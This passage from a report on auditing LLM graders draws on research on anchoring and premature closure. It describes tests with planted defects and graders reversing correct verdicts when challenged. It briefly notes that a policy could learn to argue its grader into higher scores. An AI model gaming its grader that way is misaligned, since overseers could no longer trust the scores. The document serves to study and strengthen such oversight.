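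The intervals reflect differences between texts, which are the main source of uncertainty here. If repeated scores of one text have a standard deviation of 0.5, 100 calls in each condition measure the shift for that text to within about 0.14 points. More calls would measure that shift more precisely but wouldn't show how much scores shift on other texts. Claude-4.5-Sonnet's interval is wide because the record affected its scores much more on some texts than on others.

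The average shift also varied by task. It was −0.34 for factual questions, −0.32 for summaries and −0.28 for creative writing, but only −0.05 for code review. With only five texts of each kind, the code review result justifies testing code graders separately but doesn't establish that they are safe.

Scores also fell for texts that were not close to the top score of 5. The researchers checked the 60 combinations of model and text whose average without history was at least 3.0 and below 4.5. Scores fell in 50 of them, and the average change across all 60 was a drop of 0.23. The fact that high-scoring texts have more room to fall than to rise therefore does not explain the result.

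A more serious limitation is that every prior score was low. The graders may have moved towards the prior score, or they may have become stricter on learning that an earlier draft had failed. Either would lower the scores in this experiment. Testing high prior scores would help distinguish between these explanations, because a high prior score would make a grader more generous only if the grader follows the number.

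### Whether the number itself matters

When people anchor on a number, a higher number leads to a higher estimate. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, each extra point on the wheel raised the average estimate of African countries' share of the United Nations by 0.36 points. If graders anchor in the same way, a lower prior score should pull the new score down further.

Kapetanovic and colleagues looked for this in GPT-4.1's token probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, or token, and the researchers read these probabilities for the first digit of the grader's score. They used the creative-writing text mentioned earlier, for which the size of the prior score hardly affected the result. With no history, the digit 5 had a probability of 93% and the digit 4 had 7%. With the full record, the digit 4 had a probability of almost 100%, whichever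 prior score the record contained.

The average score for that text was 5.00 with no history, 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with the full record. Including the record therefore affected the score far more than the earlier score it contained. This looks more like a switch to a stricter standard than like human anchoring.

The result may not apply to other texts. On the summary discussed earlier, GPT-4.1 behaved much more like the people who watched the wheel, and its scores did follow the prior score. They averaged 4.25 without history and 3.82 with it. A straight line with the earlier slope of 0.27 puts them at about 3.4 after a prior score of 1.0 and 4.2 after 3.9, so a prior score just below the pass mark had almost no effect.

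Results from other models do not settle the question. Llama-3.2-3B partly repeated the pattern from the creative-writing text. The record had little effect on the two larger Llama models, so we can learn little from the number having no effect on them either.

In *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, Preiss and Yang (2026) found that supplying a score had a moderate effect on the score a model gave. They asked three open models to grade 98 health research papers from 1 to 4, and supplied each possible score in turn as guidance. The correlation between the supplied and final scores was 0.32. The two scores matched in 32% of cases, but they would have matched in about 25% even if the guidance had no effect, because one of the four supplied scores would always equal the score the model was going to give. The prompt presented the score as guidance, which is a stronger cue to use it than a line in a revision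 record would be.

Preiss and Yang also found that the written reviews changed with the supplied score. When that score came from human experts, it often corrected a mark that had been too low, and the review then tended to contain more praise and less criticism. A grader's explanation can thus change along with its score, so an auditor who reads only the explanation may find it convincing and miss the influence of the earlier score.

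A test needs a matched prompt with an irrelevant number as a control, to separate the effect of the number from the effect of everything else in the record. Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge that their test lacks this control. A fuller test would add one element at a time.

| Shown with the output | What the comparison with the row above measures |
|---|---|
| No history | – |
| Revision note | Knowing that the output is a revision |
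| Revision note and attempt number | The attempt number |
| The same, plus "Upload time: 2.1 seconds" | The presence of an extra number |
| The same, but with "Prior score: 2.1" in place of the upload time | Knowing that the number is an earlier score |
| The same, but with "Prior score: 4.6" | The value of the score |

The last row covers the high prior scores that can occur in a refinement loop with no pass mark. Testing several pairs of low and high scores is better than testing one. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025), which tests language models on estimation questions like the one about African countries, uses five pairs of numbers, each 55 points apart, such as 15 and 70 or 35 and 90. This makes the results depend less on a pair that a model may know from descriptions of the original experiment.

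### Wrong labels from an earlier stage

The same problem can arise when one model checks another model's labels. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this on 441 messages from a system that checks marketing campaigns for compliance. People had labelled each message as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An earlier classifier, Llama-3-8B, had classified 219 correctly and 222 incorrectly. GPT-4.1 then judged the messages again.

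Of the 222 messages the classifier had mislabeled, GPT-4.1 labeled 48 correctly (21.62%) with no history and 51 (22.97%) with only a revision note. When it also saw the classifier's wrong label, it labeled 25 correctly (11.26%).

For the other 219 messages, the researchers replaced the classifier's correct label with a randomly chosen wrong one. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.26% without history to 68.49%. Of the 167 messages it had labeled correctly without history, it switched to the wrong label it was shown on 17 (10.18%).

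GPT-4.1 repeated the classifier's mistake on 65.77% of the first group when it couldn't see the classifier's label, and on 81.53% when it could. Only the 16-point difference is due to seeing the label. Most of the repeated mistakes would have happened anyway because the same messages were difficult for both models. An auditor who had only the second figure might blame anchoring for all of them.

These results measure only the harm from wrong labels, not any benefit from showing correct ones. Without history, GPT-4.1 was right on 215 of the 441 messages, or 49%, almost the same as the classifier's accuracy. A label from an equally accurate source deserves some weight, and in normal use about half of the labels would have been correct. A developer deciding whether to show such labels should also test the grader with the classifier's real labels, including both correct and incorrect ones. Random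 wrong labels are still useful for measuring how easily the grader can be misled.

### Earlier verdicts in the same conversation

Temkit's study tested graders that work through a queue in one conversation, with earlier verdicts that were 90% "no", 90% "yes", or evenly split. Verdicts on code changed most often, in 29% of comparisons, compared with 11% for forum comments and 6% for meals. But in the experiment with revision records, code review was the task least affected. The difference may come from Temkit's question, which was whether code was "production-ready". Five outside annotators often disagreed about which pieces of code were clear cases. A rubric leaves less room for the history to influence the verdict.

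The token probabilities add to the doubt about Temkit's conclusion that a history pushes graders towards "no". With no history, GPT-4.1 Nano gave "yes" an average probability of 13% on the code questions, and this rose after histories of mostly "yes" and after histories of mostly "no". Llama 3.2 3B started at 14% and showed the same pattern. At least in code review, these two small models became more lenient after either kind of history. As with GPT-4.1 and the creative-writing text, having a history mattered more than which verdicts it contained.

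The study also controlled for the length of the conversation by showing the two models 50 factual questions and answers, such as the capital of France, instead of 50 earlier verdicts. The average shift on the code items fell from 30 percentage points to 5 for GPT-4.1 Nano, and from 45 to 18 for Llama 3.2 3B, so the verdicts themselves caused most of the effect. This control is similar to the irrelevant-number control that the revision experiment lacked.

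Another of Temkit's experiments shows why the test must hold the output fixed. Models judged 21 items in one conversation, ordered from clearly good to clearly bad. The share of "no" verdicts rose from 7% at the start to 100% by the 14th position. Temkit attributes the rise to the models' growing history of answers, but the clearly bad items begin at about that position, so a grader with no memory would also have given more "no" verdicts.

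Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, had Grok-4.1-Fast mark the same 50 students' reports in separate calls, and then in one long conversation in alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order. Marking in one conversation changed the marks significantly (p < 0.001), while reversing the order had no significant effect on marks overall (p = 0.151). Individual students could still gain or lose from their position in the order. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the rankings from the two orders agreed at 0.53, while repeated marking in separate calls agreed at 0.67 or better.

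Keeping a running assessment of the same work can make a grader too generous. Challen and Zilles (2026), in *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, used GPT-5.2 to grade students during a typed oral exam, updating its assessment after every message. It gave the top grade in 20 of 40 attempts. When the same model later graded the finished transcripts from scratch, it agreed with the original grades only about a third of the time and was usually harsher. Claude Fable 5, also grading from scratch, gave only two top grades. The two from-scratch gradings agreed in 65% of cases, so the difference from the original grades came mainly from the method, not the model.

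However, this may not be anchoring. The running grader often gave students credit for points that the interviewer had already revealed through detailed questions, which is a failure to apply the rubric. Challen and Zilles did not vary the earlier assessment while keeping the rest of the procedure the same, so their study shows that incremental and fresh grading differ, but not why.

Reading a grader's logs has the same weakness. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a model that judged several review comments on one scientific paper in a single conversation. It rated three of them "significant" for nearly identical reasons, while experts thought them only marginally significant. The paper attributes this to anchoring on the first comment. But the model might have made the same mistakes if it had judged each comment in a separate call, and running those calls would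 test this.

### Tests on newer models

No published test appears to have varied the earlier score shown to the leading models of late 2026. The closest recent evidence comes from experiments that keep the output the same and change other information around it.

In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) took 150 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and changed only the statement about how the authors had used AI. Six AI reviewers, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, produced 23,652 reviews. All six gave lower average ratings when the statement attributed the entire paper to AI. Sonnet, Argon and one other reviewer also gave significantly lower ratings when it said an AI agent had planned and run the experiments. Disclosing AI help with writing made no significant difference. Newer models can still rate identical work differently because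 of a short statement attached to it. However, a reviewer might consider such a statement relevant to a paper's reliability, and it is harder to argue that a random score is relevant.

To control for noise, the researchers had each reviewer rate every version twice, so they could count how many accepted papers a second review would reject with no change in the statement. In a simulated conference with one AI reviewer, for the reviewers with a significant penalty, the share of accepted papers rejected was 8 to 18 percentage points higher with the statement about an AI agent than with a repeat review. Anyone testing the effect of prior scores should make the same comparison before counting a changed verdict as anchoring.

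The way a developer asks for the judgment may matter as much as the choice of model. In *Thumb on the scale* (2026), a study of AI judges for wargames, players stated the odds that a move would succeed, and a judge then set the move's difficulty. A correlation of −1 between the two would mean that the judge had adopted the player's odds. For Claude Opus 5, the correlation was −0.60 under a method that combines rules with judgment, but only −0.14 when the judge was free to decide. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached −0.93 under the first method. A player's odds can be sensible evidence, so a strong correlation does not by itself show that a judge follows them too closely.

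The missing test is affordable. Leysen and colleagues paid an average of 5.8 cents per review, and each review covered a full research paper. At that price, scoring 50 outputs ten times in each of the six conditions in the table above would cost about $174.

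## Testing whether the grader stops weighing evidence too early

Anchoring concerns where a judgment ends up, whereas premature closure concerns how a judge handles later evidence. Suppose two graders each give a revised report 3.0 when it deserves 3.5. One read the whole report but gave the old score too much weight. The other decided after page one and paid little attention to a corrected table on page nine. Hiding the old score would help the first grader but not the second, whose early view came from the report itself.

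The final score doesn't show whether a grader stopped weighing evidence too early, because a grader can disregard the last nine of ten pages and still be right if the first page was typical. Researchers who study doctors have therefore timed how long people spend on later evidence and measured how they interpret it.

### Reading times after a misleading detail

Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, gave 58 fourth-year medical students 12 written cases based on real patients. Each case had one version without a misleading detail, one with the detail at the beginning and one with it at the end. In one case, the patient had liver cirrhosis, with typical signs such as an irregular liver surface. The misleading detail was an operation for prostate cancer five years earlier, which wrongly suggests that the cancer has returned.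 Every student diagnosed four cases of each kind and never saw the same case twice. The history, physical examination and laboratory results appeared on separate screens, and the software recorded the time spent on each.

| | No misleading detail | Detail early | Detail late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy (0 to 1) | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Share of errors suggested by the detail | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
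| Seconds per word, whole case | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Seconds per word, physical examination | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.47 |

The misleading detail lowered accuracy whether it came early or late, and the difference between the two could be due to chance. Reading time was significantly shorter than normal only when the detail came early. Al Essa and colleagues regard this as the first direct measurement of premature closure. A rival theory, that misleading details make people hesitate between competing diagnoses, predicts longer reading times, which did not appear.

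The evidence on reading time is weaker than the evidence on accuracy. The average time with a late detail, 0.463 seconds per word, is exactly halfway between the other two averages, so the study doesn't clearly show that early details shorten reading more than late ones do. Al Essa and colleagues add that confirmation bias could produce the same pattern if students kept reading mainly to verify their first idea. The instructions also told students to work as quickly as possible and that "the first impression is often correct", which may have encouraged the behaviour under study.

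Al Essa and colleagues argue that premature closure is a consequence of bias, not a bias itself. In their account, misleading information suggests a wrong diagnosis, and the clinician becomes confident in it and stops reading too early. If the same is true of graders, an auditor who finds premature closure should look for whatever produced the early view, such as a persuasive summary or an earlier verdict. Telling the grader to read carefully would not remove that cause.

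Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede (2024), in *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making*, had already given ChatGPT 4.0, now long out of date, cases with the same kind of misleading detail. Its accuracy was 0.58 without the detail, 0.25 when the detail came early and 0.34 when it came late. Junior doctors scored 0.54, 0.39 and 0.44 in the same three conditions. The model gave diagnoses without explanations, so the experiment shows that the details misled it but not how it handled the rest of the case.

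### Certainty and the reading of neutral findings

If confidence makes people stop reading early, more confident doctors should look for less evidence. Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022), in *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, ran three online experiments and analysed responses from 194, 248 and 190 family physicians in England. Each physician read a short description of a patient, gave an initial diagnosis and rated their certainty from 0 to 10. Some then saw a list of other diagnoses to consider, which the researchers expected to make them less certain. All the physicians could then see further information and change their minds.

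The lists had no clear effect, but initial certainty predicted behaviour in all three experiments. In the second experiment, physicians could request up to seven further findings, which the researchers had written to favour no diagnosis. With each extra point of certainty, physicians made about 8% fewer requests, and their odds of changing the diagnosis were about a third lower. More certain physicians also rated the neutral findings as more supportive of their own diagnosis, by about half a point on a scale of 0 to 10.

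The third experiment suggests that the lists may have failed because physicians were reassured by seeing their own diagnosis on them. When a list included the most likely diagnosis, which was also the physician's own, 9.4% of physicians changed their minds. When the researchers removed that diagnosis from the list, 18.9% did, about the same as with no list.

Kourtidis and colleagues measured certainty but did not manipulate it. Some physicians may have been more certain because they had better reasons, in which case asking for less information was sensible. A neutral finding is also no reason to change a diagnosis, so the experiments can't show how much of this behaviour was a mistake.

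Kostopoulou, Russo and colleagues (2012) used a better baseline in an earlier study, *Information Distortion in Physicians’ Diagnostic Judgments*. They gave 102 physicians three cases that opened with information favouring one of two diagnoses, then asked them to rate how far each of a series of neutral findings favoured either one. A control group of 36 physicians rated the same findings in random order, outside any case, which showed how the findings looked to someone with no diagnosis in mind.

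Compared with the control group, the 102 physicians read neutral findings as favouring their leading diagnosis, and the effect grew with the strength of their belief. It averaged 1.04 points on a 21-point scale for physicians with more than ten years in practice and 1.78 for the rest. The last case then included findings that contradicted the opening information. Of the physicians who had adopted the suggested diagnosis, 56% kept it. Whether that is too many depends on how strong the contradicting findings were, but physicians who had distorted the neutral findings more were more likely to keep the diagnosis.

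Measuring this kind of bias can change it. Nurek and Kostopoulou (2016), in *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, asked 50 physicians to think aloud while rating findings in relation to two diagnoses. Half used one scale running between the diagnoses, and half used a separate scale for each. The choice of scale affected how often the physicians spoke against the less likely diagnosis. Asking a grader to rate each passage as it goes could also alter its verdict, so an auditor should compare the results with runs in which the grader gives only a verdict.

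### Planting a known defect

An auditor can put a defect into an output and check whether the grader finds it, which is more direct than timing. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, began with correct records of AI agents at work in a simulated hospital system. Each faulty copy contained one error, such as a tenfold change in a dose or a skipped laboratory check. Six open models judged 416 faulty copies and the correct originals separately. The main measure was

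Δ = P(flag | faulty copy) − P(flag | correct original)

where P is the probability that the judge flags a record as unsafe. A judge that flags everything gets a Δ of zero. When the judges saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records and Δ was close to zero. When they saw everything the agent had done and read, Δ rose to 0.75. Ghafouri also included harmless edits, such as reordered fields, to check that the judges weren't simply reacting to any change. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, applies the same principle to single steps: a defect counts as caught only if the judge flags the planted step and passes the same step without the defect.

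To test for closure, the auditor also plants the same defect near the start of one copy of the output and near the end of another. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) also controls position, planting wrong numbers 40% to 70% of the way through mathematical solutions so that a judge can't find them by inspecting only the first or last step. The defect should be equally serious and equally easy to check in each place. A wrong figure usually meets this condition, but a wrong assumption doesn't, because more of the output may depend on it when it comes early.

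A grader might miss late defects because it handles the ends of long texts poorly. To distinguish this from premature closure, the auditor can add something likely to make the grader form a view early. Suppose a grader checks ten-page reports against their sources, and the auditor plants the same wrong figure on page 2 or page 9. In half of the copies, a sentence on page 5 states that an outside firm has verified every figure. The rates in this table are invented.

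| Share of reports flagged (invented) | No error | Error on page 2 | Error on page 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the sentence | 10% | 80% | 74% |
| With the sentence | 6% | 74% | 46% |

Moving the error to page 9 lowers detection by 6 percentage points without the sentence, which is the ordinary effect of position, and by 28 points with it. The 22-point difference is the estimate of closure. There may be some reason to believe the sentence, but it applies equally to both pages. The sentence also makes the grader a little more lenient towards correct reports, and this cancels out of the comparison.

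The test needs a fairly large sample. With 200 reports behind each percentage, the margin of error on the 22 points is about 12 points either way. With 50 reports, it is about 25 points, so the result could be due to chance.

When a policy revises its work, the grader may already have formed a view by judging the previous draft. To test for this, the auditor takes a draft that the grader approved and prepares two revisions, one correct and one with a defect planted only in the revised passage. The original grader, with its conversation intact, and a fresh grader then judge both revisions. If the original grader distinguishes them less well than the fresh grader does, its earlier approval has made it less responsive to the new evidence. The auditor should give both graders the same information about which passage changed, since that alone could direct their attention to it.

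Anchoring can also narrow the gap between correct and faulty versions, because a grader that relies too heavily on an old score gives too little weight to every new fault. The auditor should therefore ask the grader for a list of faults as well as a verdict. If the defect is missing from the list, the grader probably overlooked it. If it is listed but the verdict doesn't change, the grader noticed it and gave it too little weight. Ghafouri reviewed 40 "safe" verdicts and found nine whose explanations acknowledged that a reported value contradicted the patient's record.

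A grader can even treat a defect as a strength. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 graded programs that merge overlapping ranges of numbers. It quoted a faulty line, described what the line did and cited it as a reason for full marks. The physicians who read neutral findings as support for their diagnosis made a similar error, but the more likely cause here was a lack of knowledge. When asked to solve the task itself, the model succeeded in only one of three attempts and made similar mistakes in the other two. Before attributing a missed defect to premature closure, an auditor should show the grader the faulty passage alone and check that it can recognise the problem.

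### Asking for the verdict before or after the evidence

Each word a language model writes can depend only on what came before it. If the verdict comes first, the explanation can't change it and may simply justify it. *Diverging Decisions?*, a comparison of jury procedures, raises the same concern about jurors who give their reasons after reaching a verdict.

The auditor can run the planted-defect test in both formats, asking for the verdict first in one and the list of faults first in the other. If listing faults first improves detection mainly for late defects, committing to a verdict early was probably part of the problem. The test is less informative for models that reason before they answer, because they may settle on a verdict before the visible answer begins.

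Published comparisons of the two formats measure overall reliability, not whether the judge stops weighing evidence too early, and their results conflict. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that removing the explanation before the verdict generally made judges worse on easy items. On hard items, weaker models often became much worse, while a few of the strongest held steady or improved slightly. By contrast, *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports that scores for short passages agreed better with human ratings when the judge gave the score before the explanation.

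The length of a grader's written reasoning is a poor substitute for a student's reading time. A student can skim a page, but a model processes every word of its input, even the parts it writes nothing about. The length of its reasoning also depends on the prompt and the settings, and long reasoning can simply defend a verdict the model reached early. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, judges were right 96.5% of the time at the default reasoning effort and 96.4% at low effort, so less reasoning need not mean worse judgment.

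The content of the reasoning isn't a reliable guide either. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), judges often changed their verdicts in response to irrelevant labels without mentioning those labels. Shorter reasoning after an early cue is therefore a reason to run the planted-defect test, but it can't replace the test.

### Explanations that follow labels instead of the text

An explanation based on the text should stay much the same when only an irrelevant label changes. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested this with five small open models that compared pairs of summaries and explained their choices. In most of the experiments, the same language model had written both summaries, so neither was likely to be much better. Each judge saw 1,000 pairs under five conditions:

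- no labels
- labels attributing summary 1 to a language model and summary 2 to an older program that extracts sentences
- the same labels swapped
- a credible but uninformative badge
- swapped labels, which the researchers corrected after the judge had answered

Judges asked for a direct verdict chose summary 1 in 46% to 55% of cases without labels and in 75% to 100% with them. Swapping the labels should have reversed this preference, but the judges still chose summary 1 in 75% to 100% of cases. The paper describes the swap inconsistently, so it is unclear whether the judges responded to the content of the labels or just to their presence.

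Labels can also change a model's explanation without changing its verdict. For cases where the verdict stayed the same, Tapwal and colleagues converted each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how far it moved when labels appeared. The reported change was 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. This may be the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount, since an average distance that large would mean the two explanations were nearly opposite in meaning, which is implausible. They also measured how often an explanation matched the description of the favoured label. The rate was about 43% for Mistral-7B, 25% to 35% for Llama-3.1-8B, and at most 10% for the other three models.

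Their remedy, Proof-Before-Preference, makes the judge record its evidence before it states a preference:

1. The judge writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. It quotes the text behind each note and gives no verdict.
2. The system locks the notes, and the judge scores each criterion from 0 to 5 using only them.
3. The scores determine the ranking, and the judge justifies it by referring to the notes.

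The researchers compared this with a direct verdict and with a prompt that asked the judge to consider the same criteria but did not lock any notes.

| Range across the five judges | Direct verdict | Criteria only | Proof-Before-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called a tie, no labels | 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Called a tie, with labels | 0% | 8–22% | 83–93% |
| Changed verdict after the labels were corrected | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |

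Two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties, so a high rate of ties was appropriate. Prompting judges to consider the criteria without locking the notes gave little protection, because most of the ties turned into preferences for summary 1 once labels appeared. By the paper's measure of movement towards the label, this prompt did worse than asking for a direct verdict, but the direct-verdict judges already chose summary 1 about half the time, so they had less room to move. In a separate test that padded one summary with redundant text, the criteria-only prompt was also more susceptible than the direct verdict.

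The main weakness of these experiments is that most pairs contained no real difference, so a judge that called everything a tie would have looked perfect. Planting a defect in one summary of each pair would show whether Proof-Before-Preference keeps a judge sensitive to real faults. The paper also reports no confidence intervals.

A drawback of locking the notes is that a defect the judge leaves out can't affect the score later. The judge also sees the labels while it takes notes, so they can still influence which evidence it records, much as the family doctor's diagnosis influenced which tests students ordered. In a revision loop, the judge should write new notes for every draft.

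Gozel tested an even earlier commitment, in which the judge solves the task before it sees the candidate's answer. Each run produced 96 candidate programs and selected for high scores. On the range-merging task, 90 and 93 candidates in two ordinary runs scored highly despite failing hidden tests. When the judge committed to its own solution first, none did. On a second task, reading durations from text, the number rose from 37 and 41 in ordinary runs to 50 and 75 when the judge committed first, because its own solution was wrong. This fits the view of Al Essa and colleagues that an early hypothesis does harm only when it is wrong. Developers can check for this risk by running the judge's own solutions against the hidden tests. Gozel did this with three solutions to each of four tasks, for about 15 pence in total, and all three solutions to the duration task failed.

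## Testing whether the grader gives up correct verdicts when challenged

After a grader gives its verdict, the policy's reply may defend what the grader marked as a fault, a developer may ask "Are you sure?", or a second grader may reach the opposite verdict. A good grader changes its verdict when the objection is sound and keeps it otherwise. Counting the changes doesn't show whether a grader does this, so an auditor has to separate corrections from backfires, which are changes that overturn correct verdicts.

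### Changes of mind among clinicians

The word "backfire" comes from an experiment on reflection in diagnosis. Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, gave 186 students four written cases. A control group wrote down only a first impression. Two other groups wrote a first diagnosis, listed the details for and against it, did the same for alternatives (two in one group, six in the other), ranked all the diagnoses and chose a final one. Together, these two groups changed their diagnosis in 17% of cases.

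| Changed diagnoses | Two alternatives | Six alternatives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections | 16 | 14 | 30 |
| Backfires | 26 | 14 | 40 |

The difference between the groups was not significant, and an overall split of 30 to 40 could also be due to chance. Final accuracy was 0.42 with two alternatives, 0.41 with six and 0.47 in the control group, and these differences were not significant either. The right answer was on the students' lists in about 70% of cases, so they often thought of it without choosing it.

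If the 70 changes were 17% of all diagnoses, the two groups diagnosed about 410 cases, and just under half of their first impressions were right. So they changed about 21% of their right diagnoses to wrong ones and corrected about 14% of their wrong ones. Accuracy falls at those rates, according to the break-even formula.

The six-alternative group had equal numbers of corrections and backfires, so its accuracy should have stayed the same, but it fell from 0.45 to 0.41, possibly because some final answers were missing. None of the 70 changes was from one wrong diagnosis to another, which is surprising when there are so many possible diagnoses. The participants were students working on hard cases, and those asked for six alternatives gave only three on average, so the study shows little about how experienced doctors would respond.

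Without this sorting, it is hard to interpret how often verdicts change. In one experiment, Kourtidis and colleagues found that family physicians changed 48.45% of their initial diagnoses, nearly three times the rate among the students. The physicians may have been too easily swayed, or may have responded sensibly to new information.

Eva, Link and colleagues (2010), in *Swapping Horses Midstream*, showed 256 practising physicians a simulated patient with possible coronary heart disease and asked for a diagnosis midway through the case and again at the end. Less experienced physicians changed their minds more often. According to a summary on ALiEM, an education website for emergency physicians, 66% of the more experienced physicians and 55% of the less experienced ones named coronary disease midway. The summary also reports that the less experienced physicians were more likely to abandon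 that diagnosis later, while both groups moved towards it about equally often. If coronary disease was the right answer, as the summary assumes, the less experienced physicians' additional changes were mostly from a right diagnosis to a wrong one. Unlike in the experiments by Kourtidis and colleagues, physicians' certainty did not predict whether they changed their minds.

*Avoiding premature closure and reaching diagnostic accuracy* (Krupat, Wormwood and colleagues, 2017) used a different design and found that flexibility helped. It tested 25 medical students, 25 doctors in training and 25 senior physicians on four cases. The first four rounds of information pointed to a narrowing range of diagnoses, and later rounds conflicted with those diagnoses. Participants were more accurate if they were more willing to switch diagnoses, asked for more information or kept more diagnoses in mind. Accuracy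 did not differ significantly by level of training.

The design probably explains much of the contrast with Eva and colleagues, since most changes of mind are likely to be corrections when the early evidence is misleading. For the same reason, a test of a grader would reward giving in to every objection if all the first verdicts were wrong, and never changing a verdict if they were all right.

### Verdicts under challenge

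Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini as judges of 100 pairs of chat answers. Each judge chose the better answer in every pair, then faced challenges that only expressed doubt, appealed to experts who disagreed, or gave an argument. In the main experiment, every challenge favoured the answer the judge had rejected.

| Follow-up | Verdicts that changed |
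|---|---|
| Same prompt again | 1% |
| Neutral request to reconsider | 0% |
| Challenge favouring the other answer | 49% |
| Appeals to experts only | 74% |

For 86 of the pairs, Dutta and Moharir used human preferences to decide which verdicts were right. Challenges overturned 54% of the wrong verdicts and 45% of the right ones. Because 68% of the first verdicts were right, most of the reversals (64%) were still harmful. That is only slightly better than the 68% expected if the judges had reversed verdicts at random. These rates imply that agreement with people fell from 68% to about 55%.

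The judges' confidence ratings did not help identify fragile verdicts, because every rating was 70 or more out of 100. Disagreement between the two judges was more useful, as 75% of verdicts later reversed when the judges had initially chosen different answers, compared with 43% when they had agreed. However, they disagreed on only 17 pairs. Human preferences between chat answers are partly a matter of taste, so some of the "harmful" reversals may have been defensible.

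### Why the challenge should name a random answer

A judge might reverse its verdict because it adopts whatever answer the challenger names, or because it tends to switch after any challenge. The main experiment can't separate these explanations. Every challenge named the rejected answer, so every reversal was also a move towards the named answer.

Dutta and Moharir therefore ran a second experiment in which the named answer did not depend on the judge's first choice. About half of the challenges now named the answer that the judge had already chosen. A judge that follows the challenger should switch when the named answer differs from its own and stay put when it doesn't, so the share of verdicts matching the named answer should rise. Dutta and Moharir measure this as

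steering = P(verdict matches the named answer after the challenge) − P(verdict matches it after a neutral follow-up)

In this experiment, 19.4% of verdicts changed, but steering was −0.018, or practically zero. Since neutral follow-ups had almost no effect, about 9 in every 100 verdicts must have moved towards the named answer and about 11 away from it. Some may have moved away because judges reverse their verdicts when a message expresses disagreement, even if it names the answer they already prefer.

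This control matters for judging the practical risk, because a policy would learn to argue for high scores if it could steer the grader, but would sometimes lose a good score by arguing if it could only unsettle it. The damage was also smaller in the second experiment, where agreement with human preferences fell from 63.7% to 60.5% after appeals to experts and didn't fall after the other challenges.

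The results of the two experiments are hard to reconcile. In the first, every challenge opposed the judge's verdict, and the judges reversed 49% of their verdicts. In the second, about half of the challenges opposed the verdict, and 19.4% of all verdicts changed. If the opposing challenges had again reversed 49% of verdicts, they alone would have changed about 24% of the total. The experiments therefore probably differed in more than which answer the challenge named, and the 49% should not be treated as a general rate for these judges.

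### How the wording of a challenge affects accuracy

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, compared several ways of presenting the same disagreement. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions and selected cases in which another model had given a different answer. The challenge always contained the right answer when the tested model was wrong, and contained or supported a wrong answer when the tested model was right. In another condition, the model saw both answers side by side and judged which was more accurate, with no user arguing for either.

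The first two columns below show the average results for the eight models. The last two show what the break-even formula gives, using those averages, for a model that starts with 50% or 80% of its answers right.

| How the model saw the other answer | Right answers overturned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy from 50% (points) | Change in accuracy from 80% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
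| Side by side | 31.1% | 55.7% | +12.3 | −13.7 |
| Full reasoning, formal tone | 45.2% | 66.4% | +10.6 | −22.9 |
| Answer only, formal tone | 16.4% | 31.7% | +7.7 | −6.8 |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% | +11.0 | −21.1 |
| "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% | +8.6 | −42.0 |

The blunt statement changed the most answers, although it contained no argument. It corrected nearly all of the wrong answers, so an auditor who counted only corrections would rank it first, but it also overturned three quarters of the right answers.

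Kim and Khashabi rank the methods by correction rate minus backfire rate. Side-by-side judging comes first, with a difference of 24.6 points, which they describe as a gain in accuracy. The actual gain in their data is about half that, because only about half of the answers were wrong and could be corrected. At a starting accuracy of 80%, every method would lower accuracy, and the formal challenge with no reasoning would lower it least because it changes the fewest answers.

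The 80% column is probably too pessimistic. Kim and Khashabi selected questions on which models disagreed, and a grader that is usually right would probably keep more of its verdicts on ordinary work. The quality of the arguments also had some effect on whether the models switched. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the reasoning on both sides of 319 disagreements. On average, it scored the challenger's reasoning slightly higher where the challenged model had switched, and the challenged model's own reasoning higher where it had not.

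Seven of the eight models switched more often when the full argument came as a user's reply than when it appeared in a side-by-side comparison. GPT-4o-mini was the exception, switching 46.1% of the time in the comparison and 37.6% after the user's reply. Good results in side-by-side comparisons therefore don't show how a grader will behave when someone disputes its verdict.

### How one model can be both stubborn and easily swayed

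Dutta and Moharir's judges kept their verdicts when asked again but changed them when challenged. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on two separate errors.

The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, which of two latitudes was right for a city, and recorded the probability it gave to its choice. They then asked the question again, either showing the model its first answer or replacing that answer with "xx". This time the prompt could include advice attributed to a second model, with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. The researchers invented the advice so that they could control whether it agreed with the first answer.

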